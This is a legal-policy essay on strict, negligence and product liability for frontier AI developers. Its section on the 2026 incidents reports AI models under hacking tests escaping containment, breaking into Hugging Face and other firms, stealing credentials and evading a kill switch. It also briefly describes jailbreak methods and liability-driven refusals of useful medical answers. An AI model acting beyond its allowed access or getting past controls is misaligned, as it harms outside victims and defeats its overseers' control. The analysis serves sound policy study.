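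Developers already run tests of this kind. In February 2025, OpenAI reported that its models were close to being able to give novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats, and in June 2026 it reported that one of its models had reached that level. But Ramakrishnan warns that the prospect of liability discourages developers from investigating and disclosing risks. A rule that made developers strictly liable once their own tests found a dangerous ability would give them a strong reason to test less. Independent testers could reduce this problem. If a jury assessed the model's capabilities only after the disaster, D would lose the advance notice that made a compute threshold attractive.

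The other remedy is to change the threshold as technology changes. The Commission can do this without new legislation. Its research arm published six studies on regulating general-purpose models in October 2025, some of them on compute thresholds (MLex, *EU publishes studies on AI models' capabilities, categorization, risk evaluation*, 2025). By April 2026, the Commission had still not committed to an update. In California, the Department of Technology must recommend changes to the definition every year, starting by 1 January 2027. It must consider whether a developer can tell before training that the law will apply, and whether outsiders can check this. The legislature would then have to adopt any change.

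A liability threshold should change only for future training runs, so that D knows the rule before it trains M. It should also be tied to a fixed level of danger. A model that can shut down a water utility in 2026 will still be able to do so in 2029, even if better models exist by then, unless the utility has improved its defences. EU law instead defines the capabilities it regulates by comparison with the most advanced models of the day, so its standard rises as the best models improve. France and Germany want to raise the compute threshold. If the purpose is to cover every model above a fixed level of danger, better training methods are a reason to lower it, because they let developers reach that level with less compute.

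## Testing and using a model inside the company

After D trains M, D's own staff are the first to run it. A state could therefore make internal deployment the covered activity. D would then be strictly liable from the day its staff began using M, even if no customer ever used it.

Developers already use their most powerful models internally, and Ramakrishnan notes that many hope to automate AI research entirely. A developer could also use an unreleased model to make money directly, for example by trading on financial markets. He adds that some may already do so, since the public record doesn't rule it out.

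Internal tests can be more dangerous than ordinary public use. To find out how well a model can hack, a developer turns off the filters that would stop customers from using it to hack. The test may then combine the company's most capable model with its weakest safeguards. Yet as of July 2026, no law governed the security of internal deployments (Booth, 2026, *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model*). OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which sets out how the company complies with Californian and EU rules, covers externally deployed models but covers internal ones only "in some cases".

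### The incidents of 2026

On 16 July 2026, Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, announced that automated attackers had broken into its systems. It had already reported the break-in to the police. Five days after the announcement, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that its own models were responsible. OpenAI had been testing in-house the hacking ability of GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research prototype that it never intended to release.

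The models compromised parts of Hugging Face's production systems between 11 and 13 July. They obtained credentials and some internal data, and copied four private code repositories, according to OpenAI's technical report. They also got into four accounts on other services. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity only on 19 July. It deactivated the prototype and paused training for two weeks. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) describes new procedures under which monitoring software must alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying behaviour. Staff must pause the run if they can't establish within another 30 minutes that it is a false alarm.

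OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search the records of 141,006 of its own test runs. On 30 July, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reported that Claude models had broken into the systems of three organisations, with the first break-in in April. All three incidents involved a testing environment belonging to Irregular, an outside firm. A misunderstanding between the companies had left the environment connected to the internet, although Anthropic had told the models in its instructions that it was not.

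In one incident, a model took credentials and reached a database holding several hundred rows of real data. In another, a model published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems, then used credentials from one of them to get further into a security company's network. In a third, a model broke into a company's application but stopped once it concluded that the target was real. Anthropic halted its hacking tests on 23 July and notified the victims four days later. The two victims it could reach at first had not noticed the intrusions.

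On 5 August, Meta said that a misconfiguration by Irregular had given one of Meta's models internet access and that the model had exploited a flaw in another company's service, according to Claims Journal's *Meta AI Model Hacks Another Company During Testing* (2026). Irregular replied that this was the same problem Anthropic had already disclosed.

Kahn's *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* (2026) reports that OpenAI has since acknowledged dozens more incidents. Some affected government websites in the United States and Australia, and in others agents leaked private images belonging to ChatGPT users. On 20 September, an agent that was supposed to have no live internet access contacted a public chatbot during a training run. This incident was much smaller than the July attack, but it came a month after OpenAI had announced its tighter controls. TechSpot's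 *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reported that the company's kill switch also failed. OpenAI stopped the run and then paused other work with its most capable models. According to Kahn, the company said the pause would last until it had confirmed that the gap in its controls was closed and had tested the system further.

### Whether reasonable care would have prevented them

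A court following the Third Restatement would ask whether a highly significant risk remains when everyone takes reasonable care. The July attack is weak evidence that it does, because OpenAI's own report would help a lawyer argue negligence. A monitoring tool flagged the tests on 27 June, and staff decided not to stop them. On 4 July, agents caused an outage in internal software. OpenAI made repairs and resumed the tests on 7 July, and agents reached the open internet the next day. The company concedes that, with hindsight, some early signals could have triggered a faster response.

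Anthropic likewise names precautions that it and Irregular could have taken, such as checking every route to the internet before the tests and watching the logs during them. Courts like those Boston studied would probably require these victims to prove negligence.

The September incident supports the opposite view, since it happened after a two-week pause and new controls. An OpenAI employee told Booth that it was impossible to patch everything a creative AI could do. But Heidy Khlaaf, a former OpenAI contractor who has also audited systems used in nuclear plants, pointed out that such plants often physically disconnect their systems from the internet. If a developer could do the same at a tolerable cost, a court would have little reason to call the testing abnormally dangerous.

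In Claims Journal's *AI Firms Debate Putting Cyber Tests Online After Model Hacks* (2026), Irregular's chief executive, Dan Lahav, argues that testers must get as close as possible to the real threat to measure what a model can do. He suggests that some models may need controlled internet access rather than complete isolation. If he is right, developers can remove the remaining risk only by making the tests less informative. That would be a reasonable argument for strict liability, although Lahav's firm sells such tests.

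"All actors" includes victims, so the care they take also counts. Anthropic's models mostly got in through basic weaknesses such as poor passwords, which a careful company would have fixed. OpenAI's models also used previously unknown flaws in Hugging Face's systems, which Hugging Face couldn't reasonably have fixed. As models get better at finding such flaws, victims' care will remove less of the risk.

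### Whether a computer break-in is physical harm

Even if internal testing qualified as abnormally dangerous, Hugging Face might recover nothing under strict liability. Strict liability for dangerous activities covers harm to people, land and belongings, and copying a code repository doesn't damage the original. The victim has to pay investigators, replace credentials and perhaps compensate customers, but a court would probably class these costs as economic loss. Ramakrishnan warns that the economic-loss rule, which restricts tort claims for purely financial losses, might complicate a claim even when a hacker empties someone's bank account.

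Porcaro admits that the doctrine has traditionally concerned injuries and property damage, not stolen data. He thinks courts could extend it, especially where a cyberattack leads to physical harm.

A victim has a better argument if the intruder stops a machine from working. In *Intel v. Hamidi* (2003), a former employee had sent thousands of unwanted emails to Intel's staff. California's supreme court rejected Intel's claim of trespass to its computers because the emails had neither damaged them nor impaired their functioning. That was a different tort, but the distinction would be useful here. A server that no longer runs is impaired even if it has no visible damage, but a server still works after someone reads its files. On this view, most of the 2026 break-ins would fall outside strict liability. The Meta incident might come closer to being covered, since Claims Journal cites a report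 that the model altered the victim's internal environment.

The physical-harm requirement also affects whether internal testing qualifies, because the risk that remains after reasonable care has to be a risk of physical harm. D's lawyers would say that dozens of incidents had produced stolen data and leaked images but no reported injuries. But a model able to break into Hugging Face could use much the same skills against a hospital. A court could accept that argument, though it would be relying on a prediction.

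A legislature could decide which losses to include. The ARCH Act already goes beyond physical harm for critical infrastructure. A narrower extension would cover the cost of investigating and restoring any system that a model enters, but not lost profits. This would give Hugging Face a claim without making developers liable for every financial consequence of a break-in.

### Developers and outside testers

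OpenAI ran the July test itself, so it plainly carried on whatever activity the test involved. Anthropic's case is harder because a second company, Irregular, took part. Irregular supplied the environment and chose at least one of the fictional targets. Anthropic supplied the models without their usual safeguards, wrote the instructions and could stop the tests, as it did on 23 July.

Under the common law rule in section 427A of the Second Restatement of Torts, someone who hires a contractor for work he knows to be abnormally dangerous is as liable as the contractor. A quarry owner who hires a blasting firm is still liable for the blast, and the same should be true of a developer that hires a testing firm. If courts treated testing frontier models as abnormally dangerous, a victim could probably sue both Anthropic and Irregular.

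Strict liability for testers is less attractive as policy. Outside testers can find dangers that a developer would rather not look for, and most have far less money than the companies whose models they test. If each test exposed them to liability for a catastrophe, some would stop testing and others would demand that the developer cover their losses. A statute could instead use channelling, which places all strict liability on one party, here the developer. Testers would remain liable for their own negligence, and the developer could recover the cost of their mistakes through its contract with them.

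The wording must also cover tests outside the company. In one of Ramakrishnan's examples, a developer considers a model too dangerous to release and gives a copy only to a trusted third party for testing. An insider there steals it and uses it to cause harm. The developer may be negligent if it failed to vet the tester, but the model was not running inside the developer's company. Porcaro's proposal has a similar gap because it would make the host and the user liable, and a tester with its own copy could be both. A rule for use "by or on behalf of the developer" would at least cover any harm the model did during the tests.

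Testers can also be victims. Porcaro mentions a July report by the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, that a model under evaluation had tried to breach the institute's testing systems. If the model had done physical damage there, the developer would have argued that the institute, like the zoo visitor, had to prove negligence.

### Why "release" is the wrong word

A rule limited to release would miss nearly all of these incidents, not only the July attack. Even when a developer sells the model it is testing, a break-in during the test would have happened without those sales.

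Victims of the Anthropic and Meta tests might argue that giving an outside firm access to a model is a kind of release. If a court agreed, a developer would be strictly liable when it hired an independent tester but not when it ran the same test itself. That would discourage independent testing for no good reason.

A rule covering only "internal testing" would be too narrow, since the September incident happened during a training run. OpenAI's description of its pause offers better wording. Prokerala's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) quotes the company as saying it stopped all other "training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use" for its most capable models. Inference means running a trained model. A legislature could adopt that list, which describes what the company does with a model, whatever its purpose, so D could not avoid the rule by calling an evaluation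 a training exercise.

### An internal model that talks to strangers

Internal deployment does not always keep a model away from the public. Ramakrishnan imagines a developer that never releases a model but uses it as a sales agent. The model talks to people on online message boards and tries to sell them access to the developer's other chatbots. One of these people has psychotic delusions about his brother. The model tells him the delusions are true, and he attacks his brother.

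The developer has not sold or distributed M, so product liability would not apply. Ramakrishnan relies on negligence instead, and thinks the brother should be able to recover damages even if M's behaviour is the only evidence of carelessness.

Read literally, a strict liability rule for all internal deployment would cover the attack, which also caused physical harm. But the developer's public chatbots could have had the same conversation, so it would be odd to make the developer strictly liable only because its sales department was using M. The special dangers of internal use are that a model may run with its safeguards off or escape the developer's control, and neither happened here. A court that limited strict liability to the activity's characteristic danger would probably leave the brother to sue in negligence.

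The same limit helps with internal models that monitor for misuse. Ramakrishnan describes a developer that uses one model to monitor its public ones. Suppose the monitor fails to detect a customer using a public model to attack a power station. If that counted as harm from internal deployment, the developer would be strictly liable for the attack, while a developer that had never installed a monitor would not. The rule should cover harm an internal model causes to outsiders, not its failure to stop harm caused by someone else.

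### Testing and containment

Ramakrishnan's main worry about incentives is that strict liability makes it more expensive for a developer to have evidence that its model is dangerous. If D's tests show that M can disable a hospital network, victims may later use the results to help prove that M disabled one, and under strict liability that proof may be enough to win.

Strict liability for internal tests could also discourage testing. Suppose a state made developers strictly liable for harm from internal tests but liable only for negligence after public release. D could avoid the stricter rule by releasing M untested. Victims could argue that this was negligent, but the law would still give D a reason to do it. Strict liability for internal deployment therefore makes sense only if release is subject to a rule at least as strict.

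Covering both stages improves the incentives. D owes no damages for a test that stays contained, but it pays if M gets out or if a danger it failed to look for later injures the public. The cheapest course will usually be to test M behind good barriers. OpenAI tightened its controls in August without any such law, so publicity and the threat of lawsuits have some effect. The September incident suggests they were not enough, though it can't show that strict liability would have worked better.

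The incentive weakens when the possible loss exceeds everything the developer owns. Ramakrishnan gives the example of a company worth less than $1 trillion that can release a model in two ways. Each has a 1 percent chance of causing a disaster, which would cost $1 trillion with one method and $5 trillion with the other. Under strict liability the company loses everything in either case, so it has no financial reason to choose the safer method. Under negligence, it might avoid liability by taking more care. This is a good objection to relying on strict liability alone for the worst disasters. It is much weaker for a hospital failure, because even at $10 million per death, 120 deaths would cost D $1.2 billion, which a leading developer could pay.

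I would worry more about searches after the event.

Anthropic found three break-ins by reading its old records, and the victims might otherwise never have learned who was responsible. Under strict liability, a company would owe damages for each break-in it found, which would discourage it from looking. Negligence also discourages such searches, since the records may reveal carelessness, but strict liability does so even when a company is confident that it was careful. A state that adopts strict liability should therefore require developers to keep logs and report break-ins. According to Booth, California and New York require disclosure only when an incident risks more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, so OpenAI had no legal duty to disclose the Hugging Face attack.

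### The hospital network

In the first hypothetical case, M disables a hospital network while D's staff are testing it, and 120 people die. A rule covering internal deployment makes D strictly liable. D ran the test, and the deaths are physical harm even though M caused them through a computer. They also result from the danger that makes such tests unusual, namely that a model with its safeguards off may get beyond the developer's control. D would still be liable if it had hired an outside firm to run the test.

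If strict liability covered only release, the families would have to prove negligence. They might succeed if D had ignored warnings like those OpenAI received in June and July. They would lose if D had followed the best available practice and M had got out anyway. Strict liability matters most in that situation, and the case for it is strong because D chose to run the test for its own purposes, while the patients had no say in it and could not protect themselves.

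## Offering a model to the public through apps and APIs

Once D has tested M, it will usually want to sell access. A state could make selling access the covered activity, so that D's strict liability would begin on the day it opened M to customers through an app or an API.

A public launch greatly increases the number of people who can misuse M or rely on its mistakes. It also brings in money that can pay for the harm. In *Powell v. Fall*, an 1880 English case that Ramakrishnan quotes, the judge thought that anyone who profits from a dangerous machine ought to pay for the damage it does. He added that if the profits would not cover the damage, the machine was "mischievous to the public and ought to be suppressed".

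Weil proposes that legislatures require liability insurance, in amounts that rise with a model's dangerous capabilities. A developer could deploy its model only if it found affordable insurance or its investors put up enough capital to cover the risk. Launch is a sensible time for this check because the developer can then show an insurer its test results. Before training, it has little to show except an estimate of compute.

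A rule limited to public deployment also exempts research, so D could train and study M for years without facing strict liability. But it would not cover break-ins during testing, such as the one at Hugging Face. A state that wants to protect the hospital's patients as well as the water utility's customers therefore has to cover internal use too.

### Operating a model and selling one

Courts rarely hold the sellers of dangerous things strictly liable. In *Burkett v. Freedom Arms* (1985), for example, Oregon's supreme court required that the danger be inherent in the activity and not come from improper use. D would rely on such cases after the attack on the water utility.

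A gun maker, however, has no part in what happens after the sale. When a customer sends M a request, D's computers run M. If M spends six hours breaking into the utility, D is running it the whole time. That makes D more like a blasting firm that sets off charges on a customer's orders than a shop that sells dynamite.

D can also monitor what its customers do and cut off their access. Ramakrishnan notes that providers look for jailbreaks, in which a user gets the model to do something it would normally refuse, perhaps by presenting a harmful request as fiction or as an authorised safety test. They can also catch customers who try to remove the model's refusals by fine-tuning it through the API. Weil similarly argues that AI developers can build safeguards against misuse, whereas nobody knows how to make a gun that works for home defence but not for murder.

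This control supports the families' argument that D carries on the activity, but it also suggests that reasonable care can remove much of the risk. If it can, a court would leave the families to prove negligence. The evidence on safeguards is mixed. In December 2025, the UK's AI Security Institute reported that the best-protected models had become harder to jailbreak for some kinds of malicious request, but that it had still found vulnerabilities in every system it tested.

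Shavell offers the victims a solution to this problem. He argues that courts enforce only the care they can observe. A court may never learn that a driver swerved into a cyclist because of a phone call, or that a blasting firm trained its staff badly. With a hosted model, a court can easily find out whether D had a monitoring system, but it will struggle to judge whether D employed enough reviewers, or set the alarm thresholds too high to avoid annoying paying customers. Strict liability gives D a reason to get these things right even when a court can't judge them.

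Shavell therefore measures the risk that remains after the care that courts actually enforce, not after ideal care. If a court read the Restatement the same way, the risk from poor monitoring that nobody could prove would count towards abnormal danger. That is a good argument for strict liability for hosted models, though "reasonable care" more naturally refers to what D should have done than to what a victim could prove.

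### When access counts as public

In April 2026, Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organisations, so they could find and fix flaws in their software before attackers had similar tools. According to Anthropic, the model had already found thousands of serious vulnerabilities across every major operating system and web browser. On 9 June, Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, for general use. Its safeguards pass questions on some topics to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8.

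Strict liability should apply once a developer makes a model available to anyone outside the company. If it applied only once anyone could sign up, Anthropic's liability would have begun in June. Yet most of the people endangered by a hacking model are not its users. In April, an employee of one of the selected organisations could have used Mythos Preview to attack a water utility, and the residents would have been no better able to protect themselves than after a general launch. The rule would also cover access by outside testers, and including them would do no harm as long as the developer is equally liable for the tests it runs itself.

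Strict liability would not penalise a developer for being cautious, because the developer pays only for the harm its model causes. If a restricted launch leads to fewer attacks, the developer pays less, so it needs no exemption to make caution worthwhile.

The safeguards on Fable 5 raise another drafting problem. Suppose D's service passes an attacker's question to a weaker model, which falls outside the statute's definition of a frontier model, and the weaker model gives the help the attacker needed. D could argue that it is not strictly liable. Since D's software chose which model would answer, the statute should treat the whole service as a single system.

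### Useful answers that a provider might withhold

Ramakrishnan's main objection to strict liability is that developers would bear all the losses but collect only some of the gains. He supports it with examples in which the model does roughly what it should. Besides the coding tutor whose pupil robs a cryptocurrency wallet, he describes a tool that makes sending email much more efficient, which lets a criminal spread malicious software to many more computers, and a chatbot that suggests a plausible but mistaken diagnosis, and the patient dies. But he thinks the developer of a chatbot that invents plainly false medical information should perhaps pay without proof of fault.

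He also imagines a developer deciding how freely its model should answer questions about safe and unsafe doses of a common medicine. To use invented figures, suppose these answers are worth $10 million a year to the public as a whole, but the developer's customers will pay only $2 million more for a model that gives them. Suppose also that people occasionally use the answers to harm themselves, at an expected cost of $3 million a year.

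- **For society**, answering is worth $10 million − $3 million = $7 million.
- **For D under strict liability**, answering is worth $2 million − $3 million = −$1 million, so D makes M refuse.
- **For D under negligence**, answering is worth $2 million, because a court that judged correctly would find the decision justified and award nothing.

Weil expects strict liability to slow deployment only when the expected harm approaches the benefits, since customers can cover the cost through higher prices. That works when the people who benefit also pay. Here D responds to the $2 million it can collect, not the $10 million.

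Strict liability could also influence which markets D enters. Ramakrishnan points out that consumer chatbots will reach many people with mental health problems, so D might prefer to sell equally profitable services to businesses. He thinks liability has probably driven some vaccines off the market. A negligence rule would reduce these effects but not remove them, because courts make mistakes and even a successful defence is expensive.

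The objection is strongest against strict liability that covers every kind of harm. The common law version covers only physical harm, so it would exclude the stolen cryptocurrency and most damage from malicious software. A court could also decide that an accidental misdiagnosis is not the kind of harm that makes frontier AI abnormally dangerous.

Hacking is a harder case. A request to find flaws in a water utility's software might come from the utility's own engineer or from an attacker, and D might refuse both. But D can also check who is asking. In February 2026, OpenAI began letting users verify their identity to use its models for high-risk security work. Such checks would allow much of the useful work to continue, but they would work poorly for the question about medicine, since few people would verify their identity to ask about a painkiller.

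### Subsidies for the benefits

In a passage that Ramakrishnan quotes, Shavell proposes combining strict liability with subsidies. Strict liability would make D take account of the harm, and a subsidy would reward D for the benefits it cannot charge for. Weil agrees, and notes that Congress already spends billions of dollars on subsidies for AI. He regards excusing developers from paying for harm as a further, poorly targeted subsidy, because it also rewards those whose models do little good.

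Ramakrishnan replies that most subsidies would not change how a model behaves. If the government gave D a general grant of $5 million, D would take it and still make M refuse to discuss doses, because refusing would still leave D $1 million better off. Only a payment of more than $1 million tied to those particular answers would change D's decision. The government would have to work out similar payments for thousands of other uses, many of which nobody has thought of yet. Ramakrishnan doubts it could work them out even for cars.

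The government could instead reimburse D after each lawsuit. That would amount to a public compensation scheme for injuries caused by AI, and Ramakrishnan sees no reason to make victims sue a developer first. He adds that a finely targeted subsidy is unlikely to become law soon, so a court choosing a rule now has to assume there won't be one.

He is right about general grants, which are the kind a legislature is most likely to pass. A more practical remedy is to limit the harms that strict liability covers. If D were strictly liable only when a single event killed many people, answering ordinary medical questions would expose it to almost no strict liability. The ARCH Act instead adds up unconnected deaths over twelve months, so a large provider might restrict medical answers to stay below a hundred deaths a year. Counting only deaths from the same event would remove that incentive.

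### Rhode Island's bills

Legislators in Rhode Island tried to narrow strict liability in another way. In 2025, Senator Victoria Gu and Representative Lauren Carson sponsored S 0358 and H 5224. The Rhode Island General Assembly's *Sen. Gu, Rep. Carson introduce bill to set liability standards for AI* (2025) presents the bills as a remedy for accidental harm. The House text, the General Assembly's *An Act Relating to Courts and Civil Procedure* (2025), covers developers of models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and $100 million to train, as well as developers of some very large fine-tuned models.

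The developer is liable if the model does something that would be negligence, an intentional tort or a crime had an adult human done it. No clause requires the developer to have released the model or offered it to customers. The developer's own care is irrelevant, but the developer escapes strict liability if it proves that the model met the standard expected of a human doing the same job. This resembles an employer's liability for an employee's wrongs.

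House Bill No. 5224 protects only people who were not using the model. Weil (2025) supported this limit in *Testimony of Professor Gabriel Weil Regarding House Bill No. 5224* because non-users never chose to accept the risk. The bill also excludes conduct that the user, or a company that modified the model, intended or could reasonably have anticipated. Weil reasons that existing law probably already makes those users liable.

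These limits deal with most of Ramakrishnan's examples. The novice and the criminal intended the harm, and a person who misuses medical advice to hurt himself is a user. A patient whose doctor consulted the chatbot is not a user, but D could defend itself by showing that a competent doctor might have made the same mistake.

Under these limits, a developer testing its own model would, oddly, be strictly liable only for disasters its staff did not foresee. If M disables the hospital network during a test, D's staff are the users. If they foresaw this, D escapes strict liability, and the families have to prove negligence. The families might well succeed, since the warnings that D's staff ignored would be good evidence.

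The Senate bill died in June 2025, three months after a committee held it for further study, according to BillTrack50's *RI S0358* (2025). Carson and three colleagues introduced a successor, H 8052, in February 2026 (Rhode Island General Assembly, *An Act Relating to Courts and Civil Procedure*, 2026).

| | H 5224 (2025) | H 8052 (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| **Who is liable** | Developers of very large models | Anyone who trains or fine-tunes an AI system |
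| **Trigger** | Conduct that would be a tort or crime if a human did it | The same |
| **Victims protected** | Non-users only | Users and non-users |
| **Excluded conduct** | What a user or modifier intended or could have anticipated | What a user or modifier intended or caused by negligence |
| **If the model met the human standard** | Defence to strict liability | Defence to all liability, including ordinary negligence |

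The new bill, H 8052, would have covered more victims but could have left some of them worse off. If a developer carelessly skipped its safety tests and its model then injured someone while performing as well as a competent human, the victim could not have sued even for negligence. The bill was also badly drafted, since its defences refer to a "covered model", a term it no longer defines. Castro (2026) reported in July, in *What Rhode Island lawmakers did — and didn’t do — on AI*, that the bill had failed.

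### The water utility

In the second hypothetical case, an API customer uses M to attack a water utility and 120 people die. Rhode Island's 2025 bill would not have made D strictly liable, because the customer intended the attack. This is a serious gap because the customer, though legally responsible, will almost certainly be unable to pay 120 families.

A rule covering hosted access should make D strictly liable and state that a customer's crime is no defence. Without that statement, D would argue that the customer alone carried on the dangerous activity, and a court used to cases about guns might agree. If M itself broke into the utility's systems, D would struggle to deny that it was operating M at the time. D was also paid for the service and could have cut the customer off during the attack, while the residents could do nothing.

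D's position is stronger if M only explained how such systems work and the customer carried out the attack himself weeks later. M then did much the same as the coding tutor, and D could no longer have stopped the attack by cutting off access. A statute could still make D pay, but a court applying the common law should require the families to prove that D was negligent in letting M explain the systems.

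## AI as a product, or as conduct judged by negligence

The families in the water utility case could also sue D for selling a defective product. They would usually have to prove that what D sold was defective. Liability for dangerous activities depends instead on what D does, such as running M, and the families need not show that anything was wrong with M.

A model can be dangerous without being defective. One that writes excellent attack code for security engineers is working as its developer intended, but may be the company's most dangerous model. A homework chatbot that encourages a teenager to kill himself is plainly defective, but running it is little like blasting, the standard example of an abnormally dangerous activity subject to strict liability.

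### Selling a dangerous thing

Victims who can't prove a product was defective have sometimes argued that selling it was itself an abnormally dangerous activity. The Oregon Supreme Court's *Burkett v. Freedom Arms, Inc.* (1985) shows why this rarely works. During a jailbreak, an inmate shot Irving Burkett with a .22 handgun small enough to pass as a belt buckle decoration. Burkett sued two gun makers for negligence and product liability. After a federal judge dismissed both claims, Burkett argued that designing, making and marketing such guns was abnormally dangerous.

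The federal judge asked Oregon's supreme court whether state law allowed the new claim, and the court held that it did not. The court had already imposed strict liability for burning fields, blasting, storing natural gas and spraying herbicide from the air, because those activities were dangerous in themselves. Using a small handgun might belong on that list, but making and selling one did not, because the danger arose only from what somebody later did with the gun. The Third Restatement takes the same view.

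Courts treat toxic chemicals the same way. Monsanto sold industrial chemicals called PCBs to Westinghouse, which discharged them into the sewers of Bloomington, Indiana. In *City of Bloomington, Indiana v. Westinghouse Electric Corporation*, the Seventh Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld the dismissal of the city's dangerous-activity claim against Monsanto. In *Richmond, Fredericksburg & Potomac Ry. Co. v. Davis Ind. Inc* (1992), the Eastern District of Virginia applied the rule to Carrier, which had made air conditioners containing PCBs. The judge repeated a principle from an earlier case that abnormal danger is a property of activities, not substances. Otherwise, almost any industry that handled dangerous materials would face strict liability.

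The chlorine case from Spokane supports the opposite conclusion. The Washington Court of Appeals held the auctioneer strictly liable for a tank he had sold as scrap, even though it dismissed the injured worker's common law negligence claim against him. Two narrower negligence claims, about supplying dangerous goods, survived. D's victims would cite this decision, but most authority is against them if D has sold a copy of M and no longer controls it.

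If M runs on D's own computers, the Oregon court's distinction between using a gun and selling one works in the victims' favour.

### The case for product liability

Ramakrishnan considers Catherine Sharkey, a law professor, probably the most prominent defender of product liability for AI. Sharkey (2024), in *Products Liability for Artificial Intelligence*, recommends product liability because it focuses on defects in the AI products. She models her approach on the law on medical products, which face both federal approval and lawsuits. Sharkey (2024), in *A Products Liability Framework for AI*, argues that regulation and lawsuits over medical products inform each other, and that the same framework can handle technology that keeps learning and changing.

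A court can also judge a design without understanding every step inside the model. Many scholars regard AI's opacity as a serious obstacle to liability, but Abraham and Sharkey argue that tests of reasonable conduct and defective design don't depend on how the AI reached its decision. They would not, however, treat every form of AI as a product.

Product law recognises three main kinds of defect. A manufacturing defect is a departure from the intended design, like the glass in the tin of soup. The other two are a bad design and an inadequate warning. Since every copy of M is the same, most claims against D would concern M's design or warnings.

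*How Should AI Liability Work* explains that the American Law Institute's 1998 Restatement on products liability moved design claims to a comparison of risks and benefits, which is closer to negligence. The burden of proof can still favor victims. Under a California jury instruction that Ramakrishnan quotes, victims must prove that the product's design was a substantial factor in causing the harm, and the maker must then prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks. Jurors consider how serious and how likely the harm was, whether a safer design was feasible, and what it would have cost.

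In the water utility case, the families might argue that M should have refused the attacker's requests. D could answer that stronger refusals would have made M useless to legitimate engineers, and it would win if the jury agreed. If the court instead classed running M as abnormally dangerous, that answer would not be a defence.

Mark Geistfeld, who leads the American Law Institute's project on civil liability for AI, wants to keep product liability within limits. In *Recovering Strict Products Liability for the Age of AI* (2026), he argues that harm caused by AI is not necessarily a malfunction, because adequately warned consumers don't expect a product to be free of all risk. That argument is reasonable for D's customers, who can read the warning and decide whether to use M, but much weaker for the town's residents, who never saw a warning and had no say in whether M was used.

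### Chatbot cases

In 2024, van der Merwe and colleagues found few decisions on whether software is a product. Courts usually seemed to say it was not, unless it was part of a physical object. Courts in California had already divided over social media in 2023. A federal judge treated certain features of the platforms as products, while a state judge held that the platforms were not products but let the negligence claims proceed. In 2025, a Missouri appeals court held that Lyft's ride-hailing app was a product.

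A federal trial court in Florida extended this reasoning to AI the same year, in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*. A mother sued over the suicide of her son, who had been using the company's chatbots. The court treated the app as a product to the extent that her claims concerned defects in the app rather than the ideas expressed in it. The ruling came on a motion to dismiss, so the court did not decide whether the app was defective or had caused the death. Ramakrishnan thinks such decisions may begin a general change in the law.

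The suits against OpenAI combine the two theories. The parents of Adam Raine, a teenager who killed himself after ChatGPT allegedly encouraged him, have sued for both product defects and negligence. They allege that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, moved up the launch of the GPT-4o model to beat Google's Gemini by a day. According to the complaint, this left one week for safety testing that had been planned to take months, and Altman personally overruled staff who wanted more time. Many other complaints over suicides and killings make similar allegations. One also alleges that Microsoft approved the release knowing that OpenAI had cut the testing short.

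OpenAI answers that it tested GPT-4o thoroughly, that the model passed, and that Raine was already mentally ill.

These families claim the chatbot was defective, but much of their case concerns how the company behaved. Ramakrishnan finds this unsurprising, because punitive damages, and in practice damages for pain and suffering, depend on how badly the jury thinks the defendant acted. Families would probably keep collecting evidence of carelessness even if the law stopped requiring it.

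### Statutes that make AI a product

Legislatures could settle whether AI is a product. In September 2025, Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced the AI LEAD Act, which would classify AI systems as products and create a federal product liability claim for people they harm.

The European Union's new Product Liability Directive expressly treats software as a product, including AI systems that customers use through the cloud. Member states must put it into national law by 9 December 2026, and it applies to products that reach the market after that date. People can claim for death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, and damage to their property or private data. They must still prove a defect, but a court can presume one if they show that a defect is likely and the technology makes proof excessively difficult.

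The Future of Life Institute's *Frontier AI Product Liability Act*, a model state bill, classifies frontier models as products, even when a company provides them as a service, and treats the developer as the manufacturer. Victims can also sue distributors and deployers whose conduct was a legally sufficient cause of the harm. Unlike the ARCH Act, the bill applies only if the model was defective.

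The bill lists an unusually broad set of factors for deciding whether there was a defect. A court must consider whether people could realistically have stopped the model in time, how well the developer protected the weights, whether it monitored customers, and how independent its testers were. The developer must keep records of all this for at least six years after release. If it can't produce them, the court may assume they would have counted against it.

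Ramakrishnan worries that product liability directs jurors' attention to the finished product and away from how the company made, tested and guarded it. The Future of Life Institute's bill largely avoids this problem by including those procedures in the definition of a defect. But "defective" then means something close to "carelessly made", so a trial under the bill might closely resemble a negligence trial, though with better records.

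### Harm without a sale

American product liability applies only to businesses that sell or otherwise distribute products. Ramakrishnan argues that this limit would exclude much of what a developer does, even if every court agreed that a model is a product.

- **Storage.** D guards M's weights badly, and an insider steals them and uses M to kill many people. D may be selling access to M through an API at the time, but the deaths result from the way it stored the weights.
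- **Transfer.** D sends the weights to a government agency for classified tests, and a foreign adversary intercepts them. Developers do make such deliveries. OpenAI representatives, accompanied by armed security, have carried the weights of its o3 model into Los Alamos National Laboratory in locked metal briefcases.
- **Private access and internal use.** D has not sold M when it lends a copy to an outside tester or uses M as its own sales agent.
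- **Open release without a commercial motive.** D publishes the weights and gains nothing from doing so. If D publishes them to increase demand for something else it sells, a court might treat the release as commercial distribution.

Courts could extend product liability to cover these cases. Some already apply it to companies that lease or lend goods. Ramakrishnan objects that those companies were still supplying goods for commercial reasons, and that dropping the commercial requirement would make some people liable who should not be. Suppose a hobbyist downloads M and builds it into a free app, and M gives dangerous information to a user who is clearly suicidal. Product liability can apply to everyone in the chain of distribution, so the hobbyist might have to pay for a fault in D's design. Judges could make an exception for hobbyists, but each exception would make the law harder to predict.

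A statute can fill gaps in product liability by specifying which releases and uses it covers. The EU's Product Liability Directive exempts free open-source software that a developer supplies outside any commercial activity. It does cover a product that a business puts to commercial use in the EU without first selling it, so it might apply to some internal deployment.

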